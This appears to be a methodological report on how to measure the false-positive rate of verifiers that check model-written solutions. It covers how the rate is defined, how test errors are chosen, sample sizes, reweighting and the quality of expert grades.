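# Measuring a Verifier's False Positives on Model-Written Solutions, and When Its Agreement with Experts Can Be Trusted

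## What a verifier is and what counts as a false positive

A verifier is a program or model that accepts or rejects the solutions of another model, the solver. Some verifiers give a score instead, and whoever runs them picks the threshold that turns the score into a verdict. AI developers use verifiers to filter training data, grade benchmark answers and supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Each of these jobs involves far more solutions than experts could read, so developers use the verifier's verdict in place of an expert's.

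A verifier produces a false negative when it rejects a sound solution and a false positive when it accepts a flawed one. False positives usually do more harm. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) explains that after a false negative, one can sample again until a sound solution passes, but more sampling cannot separate false positives from the sound solutions that also passed.

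Papers that measure this error differ on what to divide the error count by, which class to call "positive", and what makes a solution sound. Each of these differences can change the reported number a lot.

### How solutions become training data

Synthetic reasoning data consists of worked solutions from models. It is usually produced by rejection sampling, in which one or more solvers write several solutions to a problem and only those the verifier accepts are kept. *MatVerse* (2026) sampled solutions from several strong "teacher" models, including Qwen3.7-Max and Claude Opus 4.8 Thinking, and trained a materials-science model only on those whose final answers passed a check. *VibeThinker-3B* (2026), which trained a small reasoning model, screened solutions with answer checks, code execution and majority votes among models. It deliberately kept several different solutions to the same problem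 so that the student model would see more than one route.

Some recipes also vary the number of solutions they sample per problem. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes one, DART-Math, that gives difficult problems more attempts. This presumably helps the student, but it also means that a larger share of the solutions reaching the verifier are flawed, which matters for the arithmetic below.

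### Kinds of verifier

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, group verifiers by what they compare a solution with.

An answer checker extracts the final answer, normalises it and compares it with an answer key, using string rules, numerical tolerances or symbolic algebra. It does not check the reasoning. Its typical mistake is a false negative caused by formatting. In one case from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), the key to a probability problem was 448/15625 and the checker rejected 0.028672, which is the same number.

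An execution checker verifies a solution by running code. For a program, this means unit tests, which try the program on particular inputs. For a formal proof, it means a proof checker such as Lean, which confirms each inference mechanically. The checker can also be a custom script. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to false theorems, and had a second model write a small Python program for each of 4,707 false conjectures. Given a proposed counterexample, the program checks whether each hypothesis holds and whether the conclusion fails. Wrong programs can pass unit tests because the tests cover only some of a program's behaviour. Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers, by contrast, as "oracles" with no false positives, which is true in a narrower sense than it sounds, as the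 last part of this section explains.

A model-based verifier is a language model that reads the solution. It can be a general model with a marking prompt or a model trained for the job, and some score every step separately. A model-based verifier is the only one of the three that can assess an argument in ordinary prose, but it can make strange mistakes. For example, one model judge accepted a response to the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100, which equals −50, even though the response had miscopied the signs and left its answer box empty.

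Verifiers also differ in whether they have a reference, such as an answer key, a test suite, a model solution or a marking scheme. Answer checkers need one, but a model can work without it. A reference-free verifier sees only the problem and the solution, so it has to work out what a correct solution would look like. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tests judges without a reference because people exploring new mathematics have no marking scheme. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) uses a reference-free verifier to filter training data. The verifier first infers the question from the solution and compares it with the original, then looks for factual, arithmetic and logical errors, then checks whether the solution is complete. The developers can repeat each stage several times, and a solution enters the training set only if it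 passes every stage every time.

Majority voting falls in between. The MatVerse developers drew ten solutions to each model-generated problem and kept the problem only if at least six solutions ended in the same answer. This method checks answers against a key that the solver wrote, so a wrong answer shared by six or more solutions becomes the key.

Rankers are often called verifiers too. A ranker picks the best of several solutions, even if all of them are flawed, so Stroebl and colleagues distinguish ranking from verification. A verifier judges each solution on its own against a standard of correctness, and counting the flawed solutions a tool accepts only makes sense when it judges them this way.

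### The two-by-two table

Suppose a solver writes 1,000 solutions, and experts find 500 of them sound and 500 flawed. A verifier accepts 95% of the sound ones and 20% of the flawed ones.

| | Sound | Flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 475 | 100 | 575 |
| Verifier rejects | 25 | 400 | 425 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The main quantities come straight from this table:

- The false-positive rate is the share of flawed solutions that the verifier accepts: 100/500, or 20%.
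- The false-negative rate is the share of sound solutions that it rejects: 25/500, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are sound: 475/575, or 82.6%.
- The base rate is the share of sound solutions among all those the verifier sees: 500/1,000, or 50%.

The two error rates each stay within one column. If the solver starts producing more flawed solutions of the same sort, neither rate moves. Precision runs across both columns, so it depends on the solver as much as on the verifier. Writing $b$ for the base rate,

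$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.95\,b}{0.95\,b + 0.20\,(1-b)}.$$

The verifier has a false-positive rate of 20% on both easy and hard problems, but its precision differs. On easy problems, where 90% of solutions are sound, its precision is 97.7%. On hard problems, where 10% are sound, its precision is 34.5%, so about two thirds of the resulting training set is flawed.

### What the rate is a share of

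Nearly all published "false-positive rates" use the same numerator, the number of flawed solutions the verifier accepted, but their denominators differ.

Gupta and Joshi divide by the number of flawed solutions, as in the list above. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) does the same. Its audit of 200 cases, half of them invalid, found two false accepts, so its "false-accept rate" of 2.0% is the chance that the verifier accepts a bad solution. Zouak and colleagues also report a false-accept rate of 2.0%, but they divide by the number of accepted solutions. A human checker confirmed 99 of the 101 counterexamples that their verifier had accepted, so their rate is the chance that an accepted solution is bad.

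The distinction makes little difference in these two audits because both samples were roughly balanced between valid and invalid outputs. Zouak and colleagues also had 76 rejected outputs checked and confirmed 74 as invalid. Adding the 2 invalid outputs that the verifier accepted gives 76 in all, so the rate over flawed solutions is 2/76, or 2.6%. The two rates can differ much more with a weaker solver, which produces fewer sound solutions. If a verifier accepts 98% of sound solutions and 2% of flawed ones, and only 100 of 1,000 solutions are sound, it accepts 98 sound solutions and 18 flawed ones. The rate over flawed solutions is still 2%, but the rate over accepted solutions is 15.5%.

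Code generation researchers have long calculated false positive rates by dividing by the number of accepted solutions, probably because this way nobody has to read the rejected ones. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports "false positive rates" of this kind for several sets of programming problems. The researchers took 50 problems that their model had apparently solved and read one passing program for each. In the raw version of their own dataset, 62% of these programs were wrong. The figure was 4% after they generated many more tests and dropped the problems with poor test coverage. A rate calculated this way is one minus precision, so, like precision, it depends on the solver.

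A third group divides by the number of solutions whose final answer is correct. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) call a solution a "false positive" if its final answer is right but its reasoning is incomplete or incorrect. For one model on competition problems, an average of 8% of the solutions with a right answer were false positives. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) define the term the same way in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*. An answer checker accepts exactly the solutions with a right final answer, formatting differences aside, so this rate is again one minus precision, in this case the precision of an answer checker with sound reasoning as the standard of truth.

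A fourth denominator is all solutions. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, a model judge made 168 false positives and 81 false negatives on 500 items, and the paper correctly labels the resulting 33.6% and 16.2% as "marginal" rates. Gupta and Joshi repeat both figures without that word, in a survey that elsewhere defines the false-positive rate over wrong responses. The 81 false negatives were sound, so at most 419 of the 500 items were flawed, and the judge's false-positive rate under the survey's definition is at least 168/419, or 40.1%.

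For the running example, the choice of denominator gives:

| Divide the accepted flawed solutions by | Running example | A verifier that accepts everything |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed solutions | 20% | 100% |
| Accepted solutions | 17.4% | 50% |
| All solutions | 10% | 50% |

The last column also tests the measures on a verifier that accepts everything. Such a verifier is useless, but only the measure in the first row shows this regardless of the base rate.

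### Which class is "positive"

In this report, a false positive is a verifier's acceptance of a proof in which experts found an error. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses the term the same way, treating a sound proof as the positive result. It is also reasonable to treat an error as the positive result, as a medical test does with disease, and then accepting a flawed proof is a false negative. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, follows this second convention and uses "false positives" for pedantic rejections of valid proofs. This report applies its own definition to results from every source. For example, a standard prompt in Sun's experiment caught 8 of 10 invalid proofs. The two it missed are false negatives in Sun's terms but false positives here, at a rate of 20% on a very small sample.

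A reader who mistakes which verdict a paper counts as positive can take its finding to mean the opposite. Naik and colleagues report that small open-source models have much higher false-negative rates than frontier models when judging proofs, meaning that the small models let more flawed proofs through. A reader using the other convention would conclude that small models are too strict.

Precision also depends on which class is treated as positive, and so does F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the share of the positive class that the verifier finds. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) have a verifier decide whether an AI agent's work meets each item on a marking scheme, and they treat "unmet" as the positive class. A verifier that always answers "met" therefore has an F1 of zero. If "met" were the positive class, its F1 would be about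 0.80, because 66.3% of the items in their data are met. Wang and colleagues likewise compute F1 with flawed solutions as positives, so their precision is the share of solutions flagged as flawed that really are flawed. It does not measure the purity of a training set.

At least one scheme fits neither convention. *When Verification Fails* (2026) counts the rejection of a wrong solution as a true positive only if the verifier found the actual error. It calls a rejection for an unrelated reason a "lucky catch" and counts it as a false positive, along with rejections of correct solutions. One of its test runs, on 198 graduate-level science questions, produced 82 false positives, and the paper's precision figure implies that 56 of them were lucky catches. Those 56 are correct rejections if the verifier is used to filter training data, but failures if someone wants to use its explanations.

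Some papers state which convention they follow. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), for example, notes that valid solutions are the positive class. A formula is just as clear, because the term after the bar in P(accept | flawed) gives the denominator. If a paper has neither, the reader can check how its error rates change when the verifier gets harsher. Naik and colleagues found that one severe marking prompt pushed "false negative rates" close to zero for most models. Severity can only reduce the number of flawed proofs accepted, so "false negative" there must mean an accepted flawed proof.

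A reader can often tell which denominator a rate uses from the printed percentages too, because the denominator determines how much one extra error changes the rate. One test set in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* has 163 invalid and 37 valid solutions. In a single run over such a set, one extra error changes a rate over the invalid solutions by 0.6 percentage points and a rate over the valid ones by 2.7.

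### Three standards of truth

This arithmetic assumes that someone knows which 500 solutions are flawed. Which solutions count as flawed depends on what a solution has to get right, and at least three standards are in use.

The lowest standard for a correct solution is that the final answer is right, regardless of the reasoning. Lewkowycz and colleagues scored their model this way on its main benchmarks. Under this standard, a student who simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out both sixes passes, even though the method is invalid.

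The next requirement is that the reasoning is sound. Wang and colleagues told their annotators to mark down a solution with a correct answer if it skipped an essential step, misapplied a theorem, assumed something the problem did not grant, miscalculated, or misunderstood a concept or the problem itself. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses the term "miracle step" for a correct result that appears with no intelligible connection to what came before. Soundness is a matter of degree. Wang and colleagues let annotators overlook small slips that did not affect the answer. Naik and colleagues, working with proofs that human graders had scored out of seven, counted only a seven as correct in two of their three datasets, then reran the analysis with sixes allowed. A verifier that accepts a proof with a score of six makes a false positive in the first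 analysis but not in the second.

In the running example, the verifier's false-positive rate and precision depend on whether solutions are judged by their final answers or their reasoning. Suppose the verifier is an answer checker, and the 100 flawed solutions it accepts are exactly those that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Judged by final answers, 600 solutions are right and 400 are wrong, and the checker accepts none of the wrong ones, so its false-positive rate is zero and its precision is 100%. Judged by reasoning, the same verdicts give a false-positive rate of 20% and a precision of 82.6%. The rate used by Lewkowycz and colleagues would be 100/600, or 16.7%. Gupta and Joshi note this dependence in their definitions. Most of the work they survey takes the final answer as the intended standard, and a right answer reached by flawed reasoning counts as a false positive only if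 valid reasoning was the aim.

The third standard is that the solution addresses the intended problem. A solver asked for the smallest positive integer whose square is a multiple of 12 might misread the question, find the least common multiple of 2 and 3, and answer 6. The answer is right and each step is valid, but the solution addresses a different problem.

On research problems, the standard of correctness makes a large difference to a verifier's measured precision. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report running an AI research agent in December 2025 on 700 problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. The agent's built-in verifier, a model that reads ordinary prose, helped narrow the output to 212 candidates, and human mathematicians could give a definite grade to 200 of them. They found 137 fundamentally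 flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 solved the problem Erdős had in mind. Precision among these 200 candidates was therefore 31.5% if a solution only has to be technically correct, and 6.5% if it also has to solve the intended problem. Non-specialists did the first screening quickly, so the 137 may include a few misjudged solutions. The false-positive rate over flawed solutions can't be calculated from these figures, because the team graded only candidates that passed the filter.

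The fault often lay in the problem's wording, as with Erdős problem 728. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) explains that the source text left out an upper bound and another condition, and that without the bound the literal statement was trivial. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the first AI proof settled one version of the problem, but it was unclear whether that was the intended one. Forum participants then agreed on what the problem should be, and the model, GPT-5.2 Pro, extended its argument to that version.

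Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement matches the original problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) shows this with an audit of five widely used sets of Lean problems. The audit's automatic checks produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically certified, including vacuously true theorems and statements with counterexamples. An accepted Lean proof of a vacuously true theorem is correct by the second standard but a false positive by the third.

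Synthetic data has its own form of this difficulty. The first stage in *Self-Verified Distillation* reconstructs the question from the solution, which guards against solutions to a different problem. But it compares the reconstruction with the question as written, so if the question is missing a condition, both the question and its trivial solution pass. When a model also wrote the question, there may be no original intention for an expert to recover, so graders have to decide in advance how to mark a correct solution to a defective problem.

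## Choosing the solutions on which to test the verifier

Measuring a false-positive rate requires solutions that experts know to be flawed. Experts can find the mistakes a solver makes in its usual work, called natural errors, or one can insert an error into a sound solution. Inserted errors take less expert time and show more clearly what kind of mistake a verifier misses. But natural errors are the ones the verifier will have to catch in use, and a verifier that catches most inserted errors can miss most natural ones.

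### What insertion makes possible

Whoever inserts an error knows where it is, what type it is and roughly how serious it is. An expert looking for a natural error has to read the whole solution and may still overlook it. Insertion also allows controlled comparisons. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), AI systems reviewed a clean copy of each research paper and three altered copies. Each altered copy had one general, one mathematical, one numerical and one citation error, and each type of error was subtle in one copy, clear in another and blatant in the third. The severity labels can only be compared within a type, so a "subtle" citation error may be much easier to find than a "subtle" mathematical one.

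Experiments with inserted errors have found that omissions are hard to catch. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people and models noticed a missing premise less often than an inconsistency or a fabrication, and the models' verdicts on omissions also varied from call to call. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), a test with 100 planted errors, reports that every system had difficulty detecting omissions.

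If a verifier misses some types of error more often than others, its overall false-positive rate depends on how common each type is among the flawed solutions it checks. Suppose it accepts 5% of solutions with a miscalculation and 40% of solutions with a missing step. Its false-positive rate is 22.5% on a test set where flawed solutions are split evenly between the two types, but 33% for a solver whose flawed solutions have a missing step 80% of the time and a miscalculation the other 20%.

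When errors are planted, the test's designer chooses the mix of categories. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* planted errors evenly across its categories and suggests a way to correct for this. The correction is to run the system on real papers, count the errors it finds in each category, and divide each count by the share of planted errors it caught in that category. If it caught 10% of the planted errors in a category, each natural error it finds there counts as ten. This assumes that the system catches natural and planted errors at the same rate, which is in doubt.

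### Trojan-Bench and FindTheFlaws

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, built Trojan-Bench from the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They matched the parts of a reference proof to the items of its marking scheme, picked a target grade at random, and inserted errors that should lose the corresponding points. Two annotators then graded the results. The final set has 48 solutions and 71 inserted errors. The researchers used logical gaps most often, in 27 cases, because they are easy to control and to spot. This is a sensible way to build a test, but the number of logical gaps in it doesn't show how often solvers leave them.

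The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large differences in grade more than small ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. The two annotators reached 0.76. Every model scored below 0.70 when it had the reference proof and marking scheme, and below 0.54 without them.

Most models graded too leniently with the marking scheme. Gemini 3 Pro graded one proof 16 times and gave it an average of 5.25 points out of 7, while the expert grade was 0. The proof had defined its graph on the wrong objects, so the theorem it used later did not apply. The model deducted points for the bad definition but gave full credit for the steps that relied on it. In another proof, it treated an off-by-one error as a typo and gave 7 points in all 16 attempts, while the expert grade was 5.

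*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets whose flawed solutions have different origins. The published version (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of eight models on them. The table gives the best model's F1, with correct solutions as the positive class, and the best model's success at naming the error the experts had found.

| Dataset | Origin of the flawed solutions | Best F1 | Errors correctly named |
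|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA (medicine) | GPT-4's own mistakes | 0.94 | 80% |
| CELS (law, surgery, the Lojban language) | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 arguing for both of two opposite answers | 0.90–0.94, by sentence | 82–87% |
| Modified TheoremQA (mathematics and science) | Errors that GPT-4 inserted and the researchers reviewed | 0.87 | 87% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus (graduate-level science) | Deceptive arguments that GPT-4 drafted and experts mostly revised | 0.80 | 69% |
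| Python650 (programming) | Bugs that GPT-4 inserted into working programs | 0.98 | not measured |

These figures can't show whether natural or inserted errors are easier to detect, because the datasets also differ in subject and difficulty. The errors in CELS are only partly natural. Nobody inserted them, but half of the arguments defend a wrong answer because the prompt called for it.

The researchers also chose some of the material to be hard. They selected MedQA questions so that GPT-4 got 80% of them wrong, and they kept only the buggy Python programs that GPT-4 had judged correct, so its false-positive rate on those programs was 100% by construction. Selecting material this way makes a good stress test, but the resulting rates do not estimate the rates in ordinary use.

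### Traces of the insertion

A model can sometimes spot an inserted error by its formatting. In *FINVERBENCH*, Panda (2026) altered the financial statements of 43 large American companies, changing one number at a time by 0.5% to 20%. A figure of $532 million might become $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions, so a model could spot it without doing any accounting. Claude Sonnet 4 caught all 62 errors in the test sample. When Panda rounded the altered numbers to match their surroundings, the model caught 79%.

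A formatting change thus raised its false-positive rate from 0% to 21%. (Panda uses "false positive" for the opposite mistake, flagging a clean statement.) The effect varied by model. Qwen 3's score fell from 93.5% to 83.9%, while Llama 4 Maverick's stayed at 66.1%, presumably because that model had not been using the decimals.

FinVerBench had two other problems that any test with inserted errors should check for. In 119 of 1,942 altered cases, the model was not shown the changed number, so it could not find the error, and Panda left these cases out of the scores. Under the main prompt, seven of the 14 models flagged every statement, clean or altered. Their false-positive rate was zero because they accepted no altered statements, but they were useless as verifiers. A test set needs sound solutions as well as flawed ones to detect this behavior.

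Inserting an error can leave traces in the prose that are harder to remove than stray decimals. A later line may still use the correct value, or the altered passage may differ in style. In GPQA Diamond Plus, experts changed 165 of 198 draft flawed solutions but only 45 of the 191 correct ones, so a model could in principle use signs of human editing to identify the flawed solutions. Carefully inserted errors can also be unusually hard to detect. The same experts had instructions to write flaws that would fool a non-expert with time to search the internet, and solvers' own mistakes are rarely so carefully constructed.

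### Tests of one model on both kinds of error

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison of inserted and natural errors. The researchers trained small models on worked solutions to four-digit multiplications and 4 × 4 Sudokus. In some of these solutions, a program had inserted an error, followed by text flagging and correcting it. To test a model, the researchers cut a solution off just after its first error and checked whether the model's next step flagged the error. Some of the test errors came from the same program, and others were natural errors by a twin model trained only on solutions without inserted errors.

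On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of the inserted errors but only 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, gemma-3 recognised 83% of the inserted errors and 20% of the natural ones, while Qwen2.5 recognised 100% and 78%. For multiplication, the researchers drew 10,000 inserted errors for each of 100 natural ones, and in over 95% of cases at least one draw matched the natural error exactly. The gap on multiplication therefore can't be mainly due to what the wrong line looks like. Context is a likelier explanation. A program inserts errors in random places, but a model errs where the preceding steps make the wrong step seem right, and a similar model will tend to accept the same step.

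This is strong evidence that the two kinds of error can differ, but weaker evidence of how much they differ for a modern verifier. The models were tiny and had trained on inserted errors, so some of the gap is a failure to generalise from training. The researchers also did not measure how closely inserted errors matched natural ones for Sudoku, where the drop was largest.

Ospanov and colleagues tested two Qwen3.5 models on Olympiad proofs with inserted errors and on ProofBench, a set of model-written proofs with expert grades. The table shows kappa, followed by the average number of points by which the model's grade exceeded the expert grade.

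| Model and setting | Inserted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| 9B, with marking scheme | 0.02, +3.23 | 0.70, +1.11 |
| 27B, with marking scheme | 0.36, +1.54 | 0.80, +0.41 |
| 9B, without | 0.06, +0.63 | 0.47, +1.98 |
| 27B, without | −0.11, −3.40 | 0.49, +1.04 |

Agreement was better on the natural proofs in every row, the reverse of what Wu and colleagues found. But when the models graded without a marking scheme, as a reference-free verifier does, both were more lenient on the natural proofs than on the ones with inserted errors. The two sets also differ in their problems and their spread of grades, and either difference could produce much of this pattern.

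Inserted errors still have something in common with natural ones, because after training on proofs with inserted errors, the 9B model's average over-grading on ProofBench with a marking scheme fell from 1.11 points to 0.15. But there is no known factor for converting a false-positive rate on inserted errors into one on natural errors. The rate should therefore be measured on natural errors, and inserted ones are best kept for finding out which types of mistake the verifier misses.

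### Matching the sample to the verifier's work

The natural errors should also come from the solver whose work the verifier will check. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, treats the chance of a false positive as a property of each flawed solution, with some solutions fooling the verifier almost every time. A verifier can do very well on errors in general and still be fooled this way by many of its own solver's errors, especially if the two are related models. Han therefore argues that one has to measure the false-positive rate on that solver's own errors. The paper cites an experiment by Tsui in which 14 open models missed, on average, 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves, but caught the same errors when these came from outside. Errors also tend to get harder to detect as solvers improve, so a test on last year's solver probably understates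 the verifier's false-positive rate.

Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein described how a diagnostic test looks better when tried on very sick patients and very healthy volunteers than on the ambiguous cases doctors actually see. Testing a verifier on blatant errors and polished reference solutions creates the same problem. The polished solutions can make its false-negative rate look too low, because a verifier that accepts every textbook proof may still reject a sound but clumsy one.

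The verifier's settings in the test also have to match those in use. One configuration of DeepSeek-V3.2 graded the Trojan-Bench proofs 2.1 points too high on average with the marking scheme and 2.8 points too low without it. Earlier filters matter too, because they change which solutions reach the verifier. If an answer checker has already removed every solution with a wrong final answer, the remaining flawed solutions all have right answers and bad reasoning, and their flaws seem to be especially hard to detect. Recchia and colleagues asked models to find what was wrong with explanations of whether a program worked. The best model named the error in 77% of the flawed explanations overall, but in only 40% of a subset that had reached the right verdict for bad reasons. Human experts named the error in 26% of that subset, so some of those cases may be ambiguous.

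One can save a random sample of the solutions the verifier checks in normal use and divide it into strata by solver, difficulty and subject. The overall false-positive rate is the average of the rates measured in each stratum, weighted by each stratum's share of the flawed solutions. If the solver later changes or the problems get harder, one can recompute the average with new weights, provided the rates within the strata have not changed.

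But three solvers, three levels of difficulty and four subjects already make 36 strata, and few projects can measure the false-positive rate precisely in each. With 30 flawed solutions per stratum, or 1,080 in all, finding no false positives in a stratum shows only that the rate there is probably below 10%. Samples of this size can still reveal a stratum where the verifier fails badly.

### How many flawed solutions it takes

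If the true false-positive rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no false positives among $n$ independent flawed solutions is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

To show that the rate is below 1%, one therefore needs about 300 flawed solutions with no false positives among them. One false positive raises the requirement to about 475, and two raise it to about 630. Planning for a few false positives is wise, because even a verifier with a true rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of accepting none of 300 flawed solutions.

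Panda's result for Claude Sonnet 4 shows how little a small clean record proves. The model flagged none of the 43 clean statements, and the upper bound on its rate of false alarms was still 8.2%. (The rule above gives 7%, because it puts the whole 5% risk on one side, while Panda used a two-sided interval.)

The 300 solutions must all be flawed, and nobody knows which solutions are flawed until experts have graded them. If 10% of the solver's output is flawed, a random sample needs about 3,000 solutions to include 300 flawed ones. The clinicians who reviewed Adversarial MedQA spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. At that pace, grading 3,000 solutions would take 1,450 hours.

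### Oversampling and reweighting

One can lower this cost by grading more solutions from the strata where flaws are common, then correcting for the imbalance. Take 10,000 solutions, of which 1,000 answer hard problems and 9,000 answer easy ones. If 55% of the hard group and 5% of the easy group are flawed, there are 1,000 flawed solutions in all. Experts grade 400 hard and 1,600 easy solutions, with these results:

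| | Graded | Flawed | Flawed and accepted | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 400 | 220 | 44 | 2.5 |
| Easy | 1,600 | 80 | 8 | 5.625 |

Each graded solution's weight is the number of solutions in the pool that it represents. Without weights, the false-positive rate would be 52/300, or 17.3%, which is too high because hard problems are over-represented. With weights, the accepted flawed solutions represent 110 hard and 45 easy ones, and the rate is 155/1,000, or 15.5%. A random sample would need about 2,900 solutions to give a similarly precise estimate, so oversampling hard problems has saved roughly a third of the grading.

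The saving disappears if the goal is to prove that the rate is close to zero. If the verifier had accepted none of these 300 flawed solutions, the upper bound would still be 1.7%, because any false positives might all be among the easy problems, where the experts saw only 80 flawed solutions. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 135 flawed solutions from the easy group and 165 from the hard group, which means grading 2,700 solutions to easy problems and 300 to hard ones, the same total of 3,000 as before.

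### Several solutions to one problem

All of this arithmetic assumes that the flawed solutions are independent. Ten flawed solutions to one problem often share a mistake, and a verifier that accepts one of them will probably accept the others. Statisticians express this with the intraclass correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if solutions to the same problem are no more alike than any others and 1 if the verifier treats them all the same. Han gives a formula for two verdicts on one solution, and it carries over to two solutions to one problem:

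$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\alpha)}{\bar\alpha(1-\bar\alpha)},$$

where $\alpha$ is the false-positive rate on a given problem and $\bar\alpha$ is its average over problems. With $m$ flawed solutions per problem, $n$ solutions are worth about $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. If $\rho$ is 0.3, then 300 flawed solutions to 30 problems are worth about 81, and the upper bound after a clean record is 3.7% instead of 1%. It is usually better to grade one or two solutions to each of many problems. Trojan-Bench has eight solutions to each of six problems, so it says little about how a grader would do on a seventh.

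Running the verifier again on the same solutions helps even less. Gemini 3 Pro graded each of the 48 Trojan-Bench proofs 16 times, and for 38 of them its grade never changed.

The error bars should also reflect the clustering. Recchia and colleagues used a cluster bootstrap, which redraws whole groups of related items at random, recomputes the score each time and uses the spread of the results as the uncertainty. This matters for a dataset like the surgery part of CELS, whose 2,383 sentences come from only 55 questions. If there were no false positives, every redraw gives zero and the bootstrap wrongly shows no uncertainty. In that case the adjusted sample size above is a better guide.

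### When experts see only accepted solutions

If experts grade only the solutions the verifier accepted, which are the ones that end up in the training set, their grades give its precision but not its false-positive or false-negative rate. In the earlier example, with 575 accepted and 425 rejected solutions, the experts would find 475 sound and 100 flawed among the accepted ones, a precision of 82.6%. Both error rates also depend on how many of the rejected solutions were flawed. If none were, the false-positive rate is 100% and the false-negative rate is 47%. If all were, the false-positive rate is 100/525, or 19%, and the false-negative rate is 0%.

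In medicine this is called partial verification bias. It arises when patients who test positive go on to a definitive test, such as a biopsy, and most of the others do not. Pooling all the available grades inflates the false-positive rate when a larger share of accepted solutions than rejected ones is graded. Suppose the experts grade all 575 accepted solutions and find 100 flawed, and grade a random fifth of the rejected ones and find 80 of 85 flawed. The pooled grades give a false-positive rate of 100/180, or 56%, nearly three times the true 20%.

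The standard correction, which Begg and Greenes published in 1983, is the same reweighting as before. Each graded rejection stands for five, so the rejected solutions included about 400 flawed and 25 sound ones, which recovers the true rates of 20% and 5%. The correction works if the choice of what to grade depended only on the verdict and other recorded facts, so it fails if the experts picked the rejections that looked interesting.

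For a reasonably good verifier, a small sample of rejected solutions is enough to estimate the false-positive rate precisely. With 5 sound solutions in a sample of 85, the true share of sound solutions among the rejected could plausibly be from 2% to 13%. Across that range, the false-negative rate varies from about 2% to 11%, but the false-positive rate varies only from 19% to 21%.

Researchers may also exclude solutions after grading. Recchia and colleagues set aside 97 of the 319 MedQA questions because neither clinician had reached the official answer, and they left out 479 of the 2,383 surgery sentences because the two reviewers disagreed. These cases had no firm verdict to test a model against, but they were probably harder than average for the models too, so the reported scores cover only the clearer cases.

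## Getting expert grades and measuring the experts' own errors

Experts make mistakes, so a false-positive rate measured against their grades mixes their errors with the verifier's. Careful grading reduces the experts' errors, and a few extra steps let you estimate how many remain.

### The grading procedure

Graders have to know the subject. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges graded about 5,000 model-written proofs of competition problems in four weeks. All of them had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it, and only those with the right background graded undergraduate problems.

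Research problems need a closer match between the grader's expertise and the problem. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 77 research-level problems in which each problem's author grades the solutions. When other mathematicians regraded some solutions, they sometimes failed a solution because they did not know that a result it cited existed. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), experts checked claims in AI-written research reports and did worse even in a neighbouring specialty. For example, a language-model researcher who worked on reinforcement learning was often slower and less accurate on a report about document retrieval.

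The marking instructions should say which omissions are acceptable. In the Open Proof Corpus, a proof passes if it would earn at least 5 points out of 7. A passing proof may contain a small, easily fixed slip, miss an edge case that is easy to settle, or skip a step that follows with little work. A proof fails if it calls a non-obvious step trivial, leaves out heavy algebra, generalises from a pattern without proof, or cites a theorem that a quick online search does not find. The models that wrote the proofs had received similar rules, so judges could treat an unexplained claim that a step was trivial as a sign that the model could not derive it.

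This threshold is lower than the 6 or 7 points that Naik and colleagues required, so some proofs labeled sound in the corpus would be flawed by their standard.

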